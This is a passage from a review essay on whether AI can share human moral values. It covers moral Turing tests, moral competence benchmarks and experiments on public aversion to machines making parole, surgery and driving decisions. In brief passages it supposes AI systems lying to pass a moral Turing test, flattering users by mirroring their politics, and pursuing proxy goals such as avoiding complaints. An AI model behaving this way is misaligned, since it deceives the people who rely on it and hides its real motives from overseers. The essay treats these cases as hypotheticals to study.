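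Allen and colleagues noticed that judges might recognize a machine because it behaved better than people do. For example, it might never lose patience with a prisoner's rambling statement. They therefore described a comparative version of the test, in which judges read about the actions of a person and a machine, without any clues to which is which, and say whether one is less moral. The machine passes if judges don't rate it as the less moral of the two. But the standard then depends on the person in the comparison. A parole system that skimmed its files could pass if it were compared with a parole board that also skimmed them.

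A machine could pass either version without feeling anything. The original version also gives it a reason to lie. If a judge asked whether it had ever been ashamed of something, the machine would fail if it truthfully said it couldn't feel shame, but might pass if it invented a childhood theft.

Thomas Arnold and Matthias Scheutz objected in 2016 to using imitation to judge machines that make moral decisions. A machine could pass by deception, with poor reasoning, or while behaving worse than it is capable of. They wanted designers to verify the machine's reasoning instead, by making it open enough that people can inspect it and reliably predict the machine's actions. That is practical for the rule system in the parole example, which checks only three conditions. It is much harder with a language model, whose written reasoning may not reveal what influences its choices, as Sofroniew and colleagues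 found with Claude.

### Moral competence in language models

In *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (*Nature*, 2026), researchers from Google DeepMind and several universities propose tests that a language model couldn't pass just by repeating its training text. The paper distinguishes moral performance, which is producing morally appropriate answers, from moral competence, which is producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. A model might give appropriate answers by copying the surface of moral reasoning without any stable commitments, which *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) calls the "facsimile problem".

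Joshua May, a philosopher who worked on the roadmap, explained the proposed tests to UAB Reporter (2026), his university's news site. Testers would write questions that models haven't seen before, designed to stop them from succeeding by predicting what people want to hear. They would also ask each question in several formats, because models have given opposite answers to the same question depending on whether they had to choose from a list or reply briefly in their own words.

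Testers would then vary the details of each case to see whether the system responds only to morally relevant changes. Lying to one's spouse is usually wrong, but not when it keeps a surprise party secret. The day of the week makes no difference. Similarly, a competent parole adviser would reconsider its recommendation if the prisoner developed dementia, but not if he began to support a different football team. A system could make these distinctions without feeling anything. May doesn't think current systems have moral competence, though he thinks future ones might.

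Most existing tests mainly check whether a model's judgements match people's, as Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar point out in *Beyond Verdicts*. In *Discerning What Matters* (2025), Kilov, Hendy and colleagues instead divided moral competence into five skills: identifying the morally relevant features of a case, weighing them, saying what reasons they provide, combining them into a coherent judgement, and recognising when more information is necessary. Several models did worse than people at the first skill when cases were unclear.

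*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) replies that recent papers have exaggerated such weaknesses. Open-ended questions don't draw out everything a model could say, and markers may be unable to credit a reasonable point that their marking scheme leaves out. When leading models wrote marking schemes, these contained 83 to 89 per cent of the considerations in the human ones. This is good evidence that the models can list what matters when asked. But a parole adviser also has to notice relevant facts without being asked, such as that the shop assistant no longer works evenings.

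The reasons a model gives may also have little to do with its choices. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) classified the explanations that 13 models gave for their answers to moral dilemmas, using a scale of moral development in which reasoning at the highest stages appeals to ideas such as universal principles. The models overwhelmingly used the language of these stages, which is roughly the opposite of the pattern in people. Some models gave justifications that didn't fit their choices. The paper suggests testing models on dilemmas where the most high-minded answer is wrong.

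Even a model that passed all these tests might not share our values. An official might always see what matters in a case and explain it well, but do whatever will please the minister. His moral judgement is competent and he could give excellent advice, so we would have to watch what he did to find out that he doesn't act on that judgement.

### Choices that follow a value

*Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?* (Swoboda and Lauwaert, 2024) defines values by their role in making choices. A value ranks the options by how desirable they are and motivates someone to choose accordingly. Someone who values honesty and can't afford a book will leave the shop without it, even if the shopkeeper is busy and there are no cameras.

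Swoboda and Lauwaert adapt this definition from the philosopher Joseph Pitt, who used it to argue that technology is always neutral. On Pitt's view, if a racist planner designs a bridge to keep black people out of an area, the values belong to the planner, because the bridge doesn't decide anything. Swoboda and Lauwaert answer that some AI systems do make decisions, so by Pitt's definition these systems can have values built into them.

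The evidence comes from text-based games, in which an artificial agent reads a description of its situation and chooses what to do next. Designers can give the agent an "artificial conscience", which steers it away from actions that a model classes as immoral, or instruct it to behave ethically. Agents with either the conscience or the instruction behaved more ethically than agents with neither. If motivating a choice just means making the agent choose that way, the agents didn't need feelings to be motivated. A follower of Hume would say that the conscience and the instruction don't really motivate the agents, but could hardly deny that they changed what the agents did.

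An AI's choices may not show whether it shares human values, because different values can lead to the same choices. Suppose a parole system prefers the recommendations that will cause the fewest complaints. As long as prisoners have lawyers who challenge unfair decisions, the system will seem to value fairness. If the government stops paying for the lawyers, the complaints will stop and the system will no longer have any reason to be fair. Kant's shopkeeper similarly seems honest when he charges fair prices only because it is good for business. Testers can try to distinguish between two values by changing the circumstances, but they first have to think of the other value that might explain the choices.

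### Moral agency and a shared way of life

Some researchers hope to solve this problem by building artificial moral agents. *Acceptable Misalignment* (van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues, 2026) describes such an agent as a machine that would be governed by the same moral standards as we are and would choose to follow them. It would then share our values and not merely act in line with them. We could also give it duties and hold it accountable for neglecting them. The system that avoids complaints would fail this test because it never chose to be fair.

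This kind of sharing may require feeling, or at least consciousness. The philosopher Kenneth Himma argued in 2009 that creating an artificial moral agent would mean creating something like artificial consciousness. Van Lier and colleagues doubt that this is realistic, because there is no agreed account of what consciousness is and philosophers still dispute whether current systems are agents. They also ask whether we should want to create such a being when we currently use AI as a tool, and they warn that its values might differ from ours, especially if it were autonomous.

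The last warning also applies to people. An inquisitor who burned heretics to save their souls could tell right from wrong by his own standards, chose to act on that judgment, and accepted responsibility for what he did. He also shared many of our standards, including concern for other people's welfare. If he counts as sharing our values, the test is too easy. If he doesn't, moral agency isn't enough, and we also have to compare the conclusions agents reach.

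Van Lier and colleagues think that some misalignment will remain whatever designers do, so they want to make the remaining failures acceptable. In their view, misalignment is acceptable if the remaining risk of harm is limited and justified, and if people can revise their assessment of it. If these conditions were met, a parole board might have good reason to use a system that didn't share its values at all.

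The philosopher Joe Cruz is more optimistic. In *Shared Moral Foundations of Embodied Artificial Intelligence* (2019), he argues that an AI with intelligence as broad as ours would need a body, and that living in our world with a body would give it the same moral foundations as us. Resources are limited, so it would have to take account of what others want, and it would need to cooperate with them to achieve its aims. It would also depend on tools, knowledge and customs that people have built up together, and it could only take part in a culture if it understood how to behave there. Cruz concludes that the values of such AIs would probably vary no more than people's do.

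Cruz responds to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who argued in 2012 that a mind could combine great intelligence with almost any goal, even counting grains of sand. Cruz accepts that this is logically possible but says that a mind so unlike ours wouldn't seem fully intelligent to us. He rates dogs above dolphins and parrots by this standard because they fit so well into human social life. Cruz may well be right about how people use the word "intelligent", but a sand-counter that was good at achieving its goal would be just as dangerous. Language models have also learned to discuss almost any subject without bodies, although Cruz could say they still lack the kind of intelligence he means.

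Cruz expects that an AI without bodily reactions such as disgust would seem "off" and wouldn't quite make sense to us, because these reactions seem to affect what people think is wrong. However, he would accept simulations of them, and he counts perceiving a virtual world as if one had a body as a form of embodiment. It is therefore unclear whether his AI would have to feel anything. He also suspects that an AI much more moral than people would seem off.

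The man who robbed the shop has all of Cruz's foundations. He has a body, knows that money is scarce, and grew up depending on other people. Cruz doesn't claim that an AI with these foundations would always behave well, and he lists conflict and deception among the ways agents might settle a dispute over resources. We tolerate a wide range of values in people partly because one bad official can do only limited harm, but an AI with that official's values might advise every parole board in the country.

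### Principles people can endorse, and cases they haven't met

In 2020 the philosopher Iason Gabriel argued that AI designers should look for fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could endorse on reflection, rather than try to find the one true moral theory and build it into AI. He discussed three ways of finding such principles. One is to look for principles that different moral traditions already support, such as basic human rights. Another is to ask, as Rawls did, what people would choose if they didn't know what position they would have in society. A third is to combine people's views through a fair procedure such as voting.

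Gabriel's test is whether people can justify an AI's principles to each other. Someone who didn't know whether she would be the prisoner, the shop assistant or the victim of the prisoner's next robbery would probably want the board to consider all three. She might also refuse to let it keep a harmless man in prison as a warning to others, since she could be that man. A system without feelings could follow the principles she chose, although people's own sympathies may influence which principles they endorse.

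Van Lier and colleagues draw on Gabriel's work to explain why this test is difficult to apply. Someone has to choose the principles when not everyone can take part. A short list of principles leaves a lot to interpretation, while a long one may contain conflicts. People's values also change, and designers may fail to give a system all the exceptions and background assumptions people rely on. The rule system is an example of the last problem. People with very different beliefs could endorse its three conditions, but it would still release the prisoner whose dementia made him forget the contact ban.

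Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but wrote *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* in a personal capacity, considers new cases where it isn't clear how our existing ideas apply. Philosophers often compare a general principle with their judgements about particular cases and revise either until they fit. Advanced AI systems will have to extend human concepts to situations very different from those in their training, and Carlsmith wants them to do it in ways people would endorse on reflection. He calls this "human-like" philosophy, and not simply correct philosophy, because some questions, such as whether it is acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments, may have no objectively correct answer.

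Carlsmith thinks an AI needs both the capability and the disposition to do this kind of philosophy. He expects the capability to come eventually with greater general ability. A sufficiently advanced AI would know how people would extend their idea of manipulation to a new case, but getting it to act on that knowledge would be harder.

Manipulation is also Carlsmith's main example of a concept that people haven't worked out well enough. Brainwashing is obviously manipulative, but emotional rhetoric is harder to classify. The narrative system's sentence about the woman looking up whenever the shop door opens might help the board understand her fear, or it might influence its members in a way they would resent if they noticed. A more capable system might predict that one accurate account would persuade the board to release the man and another would persuade it to refuse. Asking the board which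 account it preferred might not help, because the wording of the question could also influence the answer.

Carlsmith doesn't think an AI's concepts must match ours exactly. An AI with a slightly different idea of honesty might still be honest in all the cases that matter, and recognising that killing everyone is wrong doesn't take subtle philosophy. His criterion doesn't require the AI to have feelings either, though an AI without them would have to take account of reactions like those of the women who named sexual harassment.

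The criterion also depends on whose reflection counts. Carlsmith acknowledges that different people might endorse different conclusions even after thinking carefully, and no experiment can show which of them was right. A bigot might reflect for years, make his principles more consistent, and remain a bigot. An AI that extended his concepts as he wished would pass his version of the test.

### Perceived value similarity

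Researchers who study trust have a measure of shared values that depends entirely on the observer's judgement. In the 1990s, Timothy Earle and George Cvetkovich argued that people decide whether to trust an organisation that manages a risk, such as a nuclear regulator, partly by whether it seems to share the values they consider important in that situation. They called this salient value similarity. Researchers usually measure it with a short questionnaire that Michael Siegrist and colleagues used in 2000. People rate, for example, how far the organisation shares their values, has the same goals and would act as they would.

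Siddharth Mehrotra and colleagues applied this idea to AI in 2021. They asked 89 people to imagine rescuing a hostage from a building, with suggestions from five artificial agents whose values resembled the participant's own to different degrees. People trusted an agent more when they rated its values as more similar to theirs. The measure therefore seems useful for studying acceptance, and an agent can score well on it without having feelings. Someone who thinks that only feeling beings can have values might give every machine a low rating, but the rating would still depend on what that person believed about the machine.

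If a questionnaire asks users whether a chatbot shares their values, the chatbot can easily pass by flattering them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes how language models can answer from several incompatible moral perspectives and need not have a stable one of their own. A chatbot might work out users' opinions from a few messages and agree with both a socialist and a libertarian. Both could then report that it shared their values. Their answers would accurately record what they believed, but at least one of them would be wrong about the chatbot.

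### The three parole systems compared

The three parole systems make the same recommendation, so testers could not tell them apart by their recommendations alone. The table applies when testers can also read each system's reasons. Several entries are guesses, because one recommendation is little evidence of what a system would do in other cases.

| Test | Calculating system | Rule system | Narrative system | Does passing require feeling? |
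|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral Turing test | Probably fails, because its figures give it away | Might pass, since officials also write like this | Probably passes | No |
| Moral competence | Partly passes, if its estimates include what matters | Fails, because it ignores anything outside its conditions | Unknown without varied cases | No, unless competence includes concern for others |
| Choices that follow a value | Passes, with total welfare as the value | Passes if its conditions express a value such as equal treatment | Unknown from one case | No, if motivation only means producing the choice |
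| Moral agency | Fails, because it did not choose its aim | Fails, because it did not choose its rules | No evidence that it passes | Possibly, since it may require consciousness |
| Shared bodily and social foundations | Fails | Fails | Fails, though it writes about people's lives | Possibly, though simulated reactions might be enough |
| Principles people can endorse | Doubtful, because it could imprison a harmless man to deter others | Probably passes in ordinary cases | Unclear, because it states no principle | No |
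| Extending concepts to new cases | Doubtful, because many people would reject some of its conclusions | Fails | Might pass, but needs testing | No, though it may have to predict people's feelings |
| Perceived value similarity | Likely to appeal to people who care most about results | Likely to appeal to people who care most about equal treatment | Likely to appeal to people whom its story moves | No, only that people believe it shares their values |

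The narrative system seems the most human, but its results are the hardest to predict. We know what the calculating system will try to achieve and which conditions the rule system will check. We can't tell from one moving description whether the narrative system would treat a less sympathetic prisoner the same way.

Tests of conduct or justification don't require an AI to feel anything, because people can examine what these tests cover, such as a choice or the reasons for a principle. Feeling becomes relevant when a test concerns a system's motives or the kind of life it has. The term "moral competence" can cover both kinds of test. The roadmap defines it as responding to the right considerations. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* also considers a stronger sense that includes motivation, responsibility and concern for others, and concludes that current language models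 lack moral competence in this sense.

Even the stronger sense might not require feeling, because not everyone thinks concern has to be felt. The answer can depend on the test people choose. Two people could agree about everything the narrative system does and still disagree about whether it shares the shop assistant's values. One might say it does because it reliably protects her, while the other might say it can't because it has never been afraid.

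## Whether people reject machine moral decisions because machines cannot feel

Most people don't want a machine to decide whether a prisoner goes free. One explanation is that they think it can't feel anything for him or for the person he harmed. If so, they should become more willing to let a machine decide once they believe it can feel. Several experiments provide evidence about this prediction, and their results at first seem to conflict.

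### The aversion to machine moral decisions

*People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (Bigman and Gray, 2018) reports nine studies of how Americans and Canadians respond when a machine makes decisions about driving, parole, surgery or drone strikes. In Study 1, participants read that driving sometimes involves life-and-death decisions. Half then read that a human driver would make these decisions in a new car, and half that a computer program would. They rated whether it was appropriate for the driver or program to make the decisions, whether the driver or program should make them, and whether this should be forbidden. On a 1 to 5 permissibility scale combining these answers, the human driver scored 4.33 and the program 2.80.

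In Study 2, which was about parole, a state committee scored 3.42 and a supercomputer called CompNet scored 1.80. Participants had just read that parole decisions involve the convict's remorse and the "emotional testimony of the victims", which may have made a computer seem especially unsuitable.

People might object to machines only because they expect them to decide badly, so in later studies Bigman and Gray told participants what had been decided and how it turned out. In one story, a car hits a boy and damages his spinal cord. An operation could save him from paralysis but has a 5 per cent chance of killing him, and nobody can reach his parents. Either a doctor or a computer decides to operate. When the boy died, the doctor scored 2.81 and the computer 1.91. In a separate study in which he recovered, the scores were 3.43 and 2.71.

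In one version of the drone study, a missile killed four children on their way to school. In the other, it killed a terrorist and slightly injured a few bystanders. Participants were more accepting after the successful strike, but they preferred the human officer to the computer by a similar margin in both versions, so they evidently cared about who decided as well as about the result. These studies don't show that the aversion is specific to moral decisions, because Bigman and Gray didn't test other kinds. They acknowledge that people may object to machines making those too.

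### What the ratings of mind can prove

Bigman and Gray also asked participants how much each decision-maker could think and feel. In the parole study, the committee scored 3.88 for agency (thinking) and 3.70 for experience (feeling), while the computer, CompNet, scored 2.73 and 1.20. Participants saw the computer as a little less able to think than the committee and barely able to feel.

To see whether this explained the aversion, the researchers used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a difference between two groups could be explained by a third factor. They calculated how much less mind people saw in the machine than in the humans, and how much permissibility rose with perceived mind among people who had read about the same decision-maker. Multiplying the two numbers gives the part of the permissibility gap that perceived mind could account for. In the parole study, perceived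 agency and experience together accounted for about 60 per cent of the gap.

The relative importance of perceived experience and perceived agency varied between studies. In the first drone study, where the missile killed the children, perceived experience accounted for about 0.86 points of a 1.28-point gap and perceived agency for 0.20. In the study where Jason recovered, only perceived agency made a statistically reliable contribution.

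None of this proves that people reject machines because machines can't feel. The researchers randomly assigned participants to read about a human or a machine, so we can be confident that this difference affected the answers, but they did not assign what each person believed about the machine's mind. Someone who already thought that computers shouldn't make such decisions might have rated HealthComp's mind lower as a result. In the surgery and drone studies, participants rated permissibility before they rated the machine's mind, so some may have been justifying an answer they had already given.

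Worry about accountability could also affect both ratings. A patient's family can sue a doctor or have him struck off, but it is less clear what they can do about a computer. People who worry about this may be less accepting of the computer and less inclined to think it has a mind. The analysis would then attribute some of the effect of this worry to perceived mind.

The effect of perceived experience is also hard to isolate because almost all participants gave the machine close to the lowest possible score for it. In the study with both drone outcomes, the average was 1.10 on a scale that starts at 1. A statistical analysis can therefore hardly separate people's response to a machine's inability to feel from their response to its being a machine. A better test would change how capable of feeling the machine seems and see whether people become more accepting.

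### Three attempts to reduce the aversion

In Study 8, Bigman and Gray tested whether people would object less to a machine making moral decisions if it seemed more able to feel. They played 240 people a recording of the machine, HealthComp. One group heard an expressionless computer voice say it had no emotions, and the other heard an expressive voice say it could experience them. Perceived experience was higher with the expressive voice (1.95 versus 1.14), but permissibility was only slightly higher (2.43 versus 2.29), a difference small enough to be due to chance.

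This result counts against the researchers' own explanation, but the test was weak. Even with the expressive voice, HealthComp's experience score was far below the 3.96 that Dr Jones received when Jason died. In the two surgery studies, each extra point of perceived experience was associated with a rise of roughly 0.13 to 0.26 points in permissibility. At that rate, the recording should have raised permissibility by only 0.1 to 0.2 points by making HealthComp seem more able to feel. The study was too small to detect such a change reliably, and its result is compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.1 points to a rise of about 0.4.

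The expressive voice made HealthComp seem better at both thinking and feeling. A mediation analysis suggests that these two changes together raised permissibility ratings by about 0.56 points, but that something else about the voice lowered them by 0.42. Bigman and Gray suspect the "uncanny valley", the unease people feel when a machine seems almost human. That is plausible, but they didn't report measuring unease, and this analysis has the same weaknesses as the earlier ones.

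The other two attempts had nothing to do with feeling. In one, 100 people chose who should decide about Jason's operation. Sixty-four chose Dr Jones with a recommendation from HealthComp, 32 chose Dr Jones alone, and only four chose HealthComp. Most people therefore accepted an unfeeling machine's involvement as long as a human made the final decision. The parole board in the running example already uses its three systems this way.

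The last attempt gave the computer a better record. When the doctor and the computer both had a 75 per cent success rate, 7 per cent of people chose the computer. When the computer's rate was 95 per cent, 72 per cent chose it. But this advantage disappeared when each participant rated only one decision-maker. All of them knew that doctors succeed 75 per cent of the time on average, yet a computer with a 95 per cent success rate scored 2.63, while an average doctor scored 2.94. The computer's record seems to have mattered much more when people had to choose between the computer and the doctor.

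Bigman and Gray did find that perceived feeling matters for a human decision-maker. In a further experiment with 485 people, they described the officer who ordered the drone strike as having either a high or a low capacity to feel. He scored 3.24 when described as high and 2.76 when described as low. Because the researchers varied the description themselves, the difference is evidence that perceived feeling affects the score. This effect may not carry over to machines, because an officer who feels very little might remind people of a psychopath, while people expect a computer to feel nothing.

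### An AI judge with empathy

There is better evidence that empathy can make a machine more acceptable. In *Heartless Rulez! Mechanical objectivity, empathic understanding, and the permissibility of AI*, Schenk (2025) asked 793 university students in Switzerland about an AI that decides, without human involvement, whether to convict or acquit someone of an assault that caused minor injuries.

Schenk told students either that the AI would always reach the same decision given the same events, or that it would not. They also read either that it could empathise with the accused and the victim, and that this influenced its decision, or that it could not. Nearly all the students rated all four combinations, which produced 3,007 judgements.

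On a five-point scale, empathy raised permissibility by 0.45 points, and consistency raised it by 0.26. Both effects were statistically reliable, and so was the difference between them. Students wanted the consistency that the rule system offers, but they gave more weight to empathy, which the narrative system at least appears to have.

Schenk had no human judge for comparison, so we can't tell how much of the usual aversion empathy would remove. As a rough guide, 0.45 points is a little over a quarter of the gap between the computer and the committee in Bigman and Gray's parole study. The two studies used different questions and populations, so the real proportion could be much higher or lower.

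Empathy also had a larger effect on students with a stronger "social orientation", which Schenk measured with five questions, for example about whether students valued connections with other people and wanted to help society. In the analysis that included this measure, empathy added 0.44 points for a student with average social orientation. This effect grew by 0.26 points for each extra point of social orientation, also on a five-point scale, so empathy added 0.70 points for a student one point above average and 0.18 points for a student one point below.

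A whole point is a large difference on this scale, and more typical students differed by less. Empathy mattered nearly twice as much to students one standard deviation above average as to those one standard deviation below. Socially oriented students were also less willing in general to let an AI judge decide. So the people who most want a judge to have empathy seem to be the hardest to persuade that a machine should judge.

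The model explains little of the variation in students' answers. The AI's two features, together with student traits such as gender and field of study, accounted for 6 per cent of it, and adding social orientation and interest in technology raised this to 8 per cent. Empathy can still have a real effect, but it is a poor predictor of whether a particular student would accept the AI. Many students presumably had firm views about AI judges that neither feature changed.

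The data are also fairly old. Schenk collected them between 2021 and 2023, and even in 2023 only 37 per cent of people in Switzerland had used AI systems of this kind. Someone who now talks to a sympathetic chatbot every day might find an empathic AI judge more believable or be more suspicious of it.

### Why the two experiments differ

Schenk told the students that the machine could empathise, so they didn't have to decide whether it could. Bigman and Gray's participants heard a recording of a machine claiming to have emotions, and the ratings suggest that most of them didn't believe it. The two results are compatible if people would welcome a machine with empathy but don't trust one that says it has some. In that case, the recording is better evidence of what a developer could achieve with a warm voice, because Schenk's students were responding to an imaginary AI.

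The students could also compare an AI that had empathy with one that didn't. This may have enlarged the effect by drawing attention to the difference and revealing the experiment's purpose. Bigman and Gray's study of expertise gives good reason to suspect this. In that study, a better success rate had a large effect on people who compared the computer with a doctor, but no reliable effect on people who rated only one of them. Participants in the recording study couldn't make such a comparison because each heard only one voice.

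How the machine used its feelings may also have mattered. Schenk's AI used its empathy in reaching a verdict. A student could reasonably assume that it would therefore consider why the accused acted as he did and how badly the victim suffered, though cognitive empathy might be enough for that. The statement therefore doesn't distinguish between preferring a judge who feels and preferring one who looks at the whole case. Feelings may also seem more relevant to judging a person than to weighing the risks of an operation.

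The results may not conflict. The recording could have raised permissibility by as much as 0.4 points without the study reliably detecting it, which is close to Schenk's estimate. To find out which explanation is right, researchers could show each person a single AI and include a human judge for comparison. They would separately vary whether the AI feels anything and whether it considers the circumstances of the people involved. They would also need to check what participants believed.

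A company that learned from Schenk that people prefer an empathic judge could give an ordinary system a caring manner. Schenk warns about this and notes that critics call it "humanwashing" and consider it deceptive.

### Blaming a machine as we would blame a person

Zhang and colleagues found that perceived agency (the ability to plan and act) mattered more than perceived experience (the ability to feel), although they asked a different question. They presented 625 British participants with nine stories about "Alice". In one, she swerves to avoid a falling tree and injures a pedestrian, and in another, her salary decisions consistently favour men. Some participants read that Alice was a human. The rest read that she was a machine with high or low agency and high or low experience.

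Participants rated how wrong, how harmful and how intentional each action was. The researchers then estimated how judgements of wrongness depended on the other two ratings, using an equation of this form:

wrongness = *a* + *b* × harm + *c* × intention + *d* × harm × intention

All the ratings run from 0 to 1. For a human, the estimated values of *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* were 0.161, 0.204, 0.372 and 0.226. For a machine with low agency, they were 0.198, 0.380, 0.222 and zero, so wrongness depended more on the harm done and less on intention than it did for a human. For a machine with high agency, they were 0.198, 0.215, 0.222 and 0.310.

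| Action | Human | Machine with high agency | Machine with low agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe harm, wholly accidental | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.58 |
| Severe harm, fully intended | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.80 |

People judged the machine with high agency much as they judged a human. Compared with a machine with low agency, they excused its accidents more readily but condemned its deliberate harms more severely. No estimate for the ability to feel was reliable in both versions of the analysis, so the researchers left that ability out of the final equations.

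This doesn't contradict Schenk, because how wrong a decision was is a different question from who should have made it. We might judge a ten-year-old's mistake by the same principles as an adult's and still not let the child sit on a parole board. Ratings of wrongness may also depend especially on agency, because intending something requires the ability to plan. Zhang and colleagues suggest that narrower capacities, such as feeling guilt or remorse, might still matter, but their experiment didn't test these separately. A prisoner who had to choose between two unfeeling machines might well care whether either could regret a mistake, even if he didn't care how people would assign blame.

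### Emotions towards AI drivers in China

The participants in these studies all came from North America or Europe. Bigman and Gray wondered whether people in Japan, who may be more used to robots, would be more accepting. *Permissibility, Moral Emotions, and Perceived Moral Agency in Autonomous Driving Dilemmas* (Dong, You and Li, 2025) provides some evidence from China, but it can't settle the question about Japan.

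In the first of two experiments, 254 people read about an out-of-control car that will hit two pedestrians unless its driver, either a human or an equally skilled AI, swerves and hits one. Participants rated permissibility before and after they learned what the driver chose. The overall rating was 3.52 for the human and 2.72 for the AI. Participants also felt more anger and fear, and less sympathy, when the AI decided.

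The second experiment, with 269 people, put the car on a cliff road, where swerving would save two pedestrians but kill the person in the driver's seat. Before participants knew the outcome, the human scored 4.00 and the AI 2.27. This gap is as large as those in the North American studies, so the aversion isn't confined to the West. It also doesn't seem to come entirely from unfamiliarity, since more than half the participants in both experiments said they had experience with fully self-driving vehicles. But most of them were young, and the researchers didn't check whether those with experience answered differently.

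The gap nearly disappeared when the car stayed on the road and killed the pedestrians. The human driver's score fell from 4.03 to 2.92, while the AI's rose from 2.24 to 2.77. Participants felt more gratitude and less anger and contempt towards the AI than towards the human for the same choice. When the car went over the cliff instead, they felt more anger, contempt, disgust and fear towards the AI.

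Dong and colleagues suggest that people expect a car to protect its owner. A man may look selfish if he saves himself and two other people die as a result, but a car that saves its driver is doing what he bought it for. Whatever the explanation, the AI became almost as acceptable as the human without seeming any more able to feel. Its acceptability depended on the choice it made and perhaps on whom people thought it should serve.

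The researchers also think people resist AI drivers partly because the AI lacks emotions, but they didn't test this. They measured participants' own emotions but not their beliefs about the AI's. Someone might fear an AI driver because it has no compassion, because its software might fail, or because it might sacrifice him. The researchers did measure perceived moral agency, which they defined as how well the decision-maker seemed able to understand right and wrong and act accordingly. Participants rated the human somewhat higher than the AI in both experiments. In the cliff experiment, participants who rated the decision-maker's moral agency higher were less likely to lower their permissibility ratings after learning the outcome, while those who felt disgust were more likely to lower them. These are correlations, so, like the mediation analyses, they leave the cause uncertain.

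### Objections that have nothing to do with feeling

An experiment about empathy can make a machine's lack of empathy seem a more important objection than it usually is, because people have many others. In a broader study, *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) surveyed 589 Americans on 100 ways of using or treating AI, from thanking an assistant to letting an AI determine criminal sentences. Each participant rated the acceptability of 12 of these and ticked which of five descriptions applied to each: risky, beneficial to someone, dishonest, unnatural, and reducing accountability.

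These five qualities predicted 91.4 per cent of the variation in acceptability between the 100 items. Risk and benefit alone predicted 69.6 per cent, so people were weighing more than the likely results. Letting an AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons was the least acceptable item, with an average rating of 1.31 out of 7. Most people thought it was risky, unnatural and bad for accountability, and hardly anyone saw a benefit.

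This figure is much higher than Schenk's 6 to 8 per cent, but the two measure different things. Eriksson and colleagues predicted average ratings, which smooth out disagreements between individuals, while Schenk tried to predict each student's answer about a single use of AI. Participants in the American study may also have ticked "risky" or "dishonest" because they already disliked a use. When the researchers corrected for this by giving equal weight to people who accepted a use and people who rejected it, the five qualities still predicted 46.6 per cent of the variation.

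The ability to feel is not one of the five, but it could still matter, because an AI judge might seem unnatural or risky precisely because it feels nothing for the people in front of it. Among uses by organisations, one that everybody considered unnatural would score about 2.6 points lower than an otherwise similar one that nobody did. We don't know how much of this is an objection to unfeeling machines and how much is a dislike of anything new. Americans with more experience of AI tended to be more accepting, which suggests that some of the resistance may fade.

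The same survey gives another reason to doubt that machines can win acceptance by claiming to have feelings. Participants found it fairly acceptable, at 5.24 out of 7, for an organisation to shut down an AI that says it is conscious and asks to go on existing. They gave 4.75 to deleting a personal AI companion that says it has developed feelings and asks not to be "killed". Many people evidently don't believe such claims or give them little weight. HealthComp's listeners may have reacted similarly to its talk of emotions.

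Accountability reliably made a difference for uses by organisations, such as businesses, schools and courts, but not for personal uses. Empathy would not remove this objection. The shop assistant might believe that the narrative system feels for her and still not want it to decide whether the man who robbed her goes free. If the decision turned out badly, she would want someone to answer for it, and the machine's sympathy would not establish who.

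## How acceptance depends on the kind of moral reasoning an AI shows

In most experiments on machine decisions, participants learned who decided and what happened, but not how the decision-maker reasoned. Some of the resistance to machines may be resistance to the cold calculation people expect from them. If so, people should also distrust a human who reasons that way, and an AI that reasoned differently might gain some trust without feeling anything.

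### Trust in people who refuse to sacrifice someone

In at least one famous case, the footbridge dilemma, people are less trusting of humans who decide by weighing consequences. Everett, Pizarro and Crockett (2016), in *Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments*, showed Americans two answers to the dilemma. One person would push a man off the bridge because "it is better to save five lives rather than one". The other refused because killing people is wrong even if it has good consequences. Participants rated the person who refused as more moral and more trustworthy, by just over a standard deviation on each measure, which is a large difference.

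In a later experiment, each participant played a game for real money with only one of these people. The participant could send the other player some or all of a small sum, which the researchers then multiplied, and the other player could return part of it or keep everything. Participants sent 59 per cent of their money to someone who had refused to push the man and 40 per cent to someone who would have pushed him.

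Participants who would have pushed the man themselves generally had no clear preference between the two, so agreement alone doesn't explain this result. If it did, they would have favoured the one who shared their view.

Participants did not object to every sacrifice. When flipping a switch would divert the trolley towards one person, they trusted people who would flip it about as much as people who wouldn't. Pushing the man is different because it uses his body to stop the trolley, whereas the person on the other track dies as a side effect. Participants still preferred the person who refused when the man would fall through a trapdoor, so physical violence isn't the whole explanation.

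Another experiment described a wounded soldier whom the enemy would torture to death. In one version he begs his commander to kill him, and in the other he begs the commander not to. Participants put more trust in people whose answer respected the soldier's wishes. Whether those people cited his wishes or gave a different reason made no reliable difference to that trust.

The calculating system in the parole example would keep a harmless man in prison if this deterred enough robberies. It would also keep a dangerous man in prison to protect his likely victims. Both are utilitarian judgements, but the first uses the prisoner to influence other people. If these results carry over to parole, people would distrust the system much more for the first judgement than the second.

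### Whether reluctance is a sign of feeling

Everett and colleagues tested whether someone who would push the man seems less alarming if he found the choice hard. They told 292 people that he had found the decision either very difficult or very easy. Participants rated him as more moral if he had found it difficult, by about half a standard deviation. They also rated him as a little more trustworthy, but that difference could have been due to chance, and they didn't send him reliably more money. Reluctance seems to improve people's opinion of a utilitarian's morals more than their willingness to rely on him.

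Everett and colleagues interpret difficulty as evidence that the person also feels the pull of the rule against killing. The difficulty could come from a feeling, such as horror at the thought of pushing someone, but a judge can also find a case difficult because the arguments on each side are equally good. A system without feelings could find a case difficult for the second reason, for example if it estimated that release and prison would do almost the same amount of harm. Participants learned only that the choice had been very difficult, so we don't know which kind of difficulty they had in mind.

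A language model can also easily write that it agonised over a prisoner's case. Few of the people who heard a computer voice claim to have emotions seem to have believed it, and they might be just as sceptical of a computer that claimed to be reluctant. A better sign would be if the system refused to harm one person for a small benefit to others and agreed only when the stakes were very high. That would show it gave the harm some weight, though not that it felt anything.

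### Leaders and people who share our judgements

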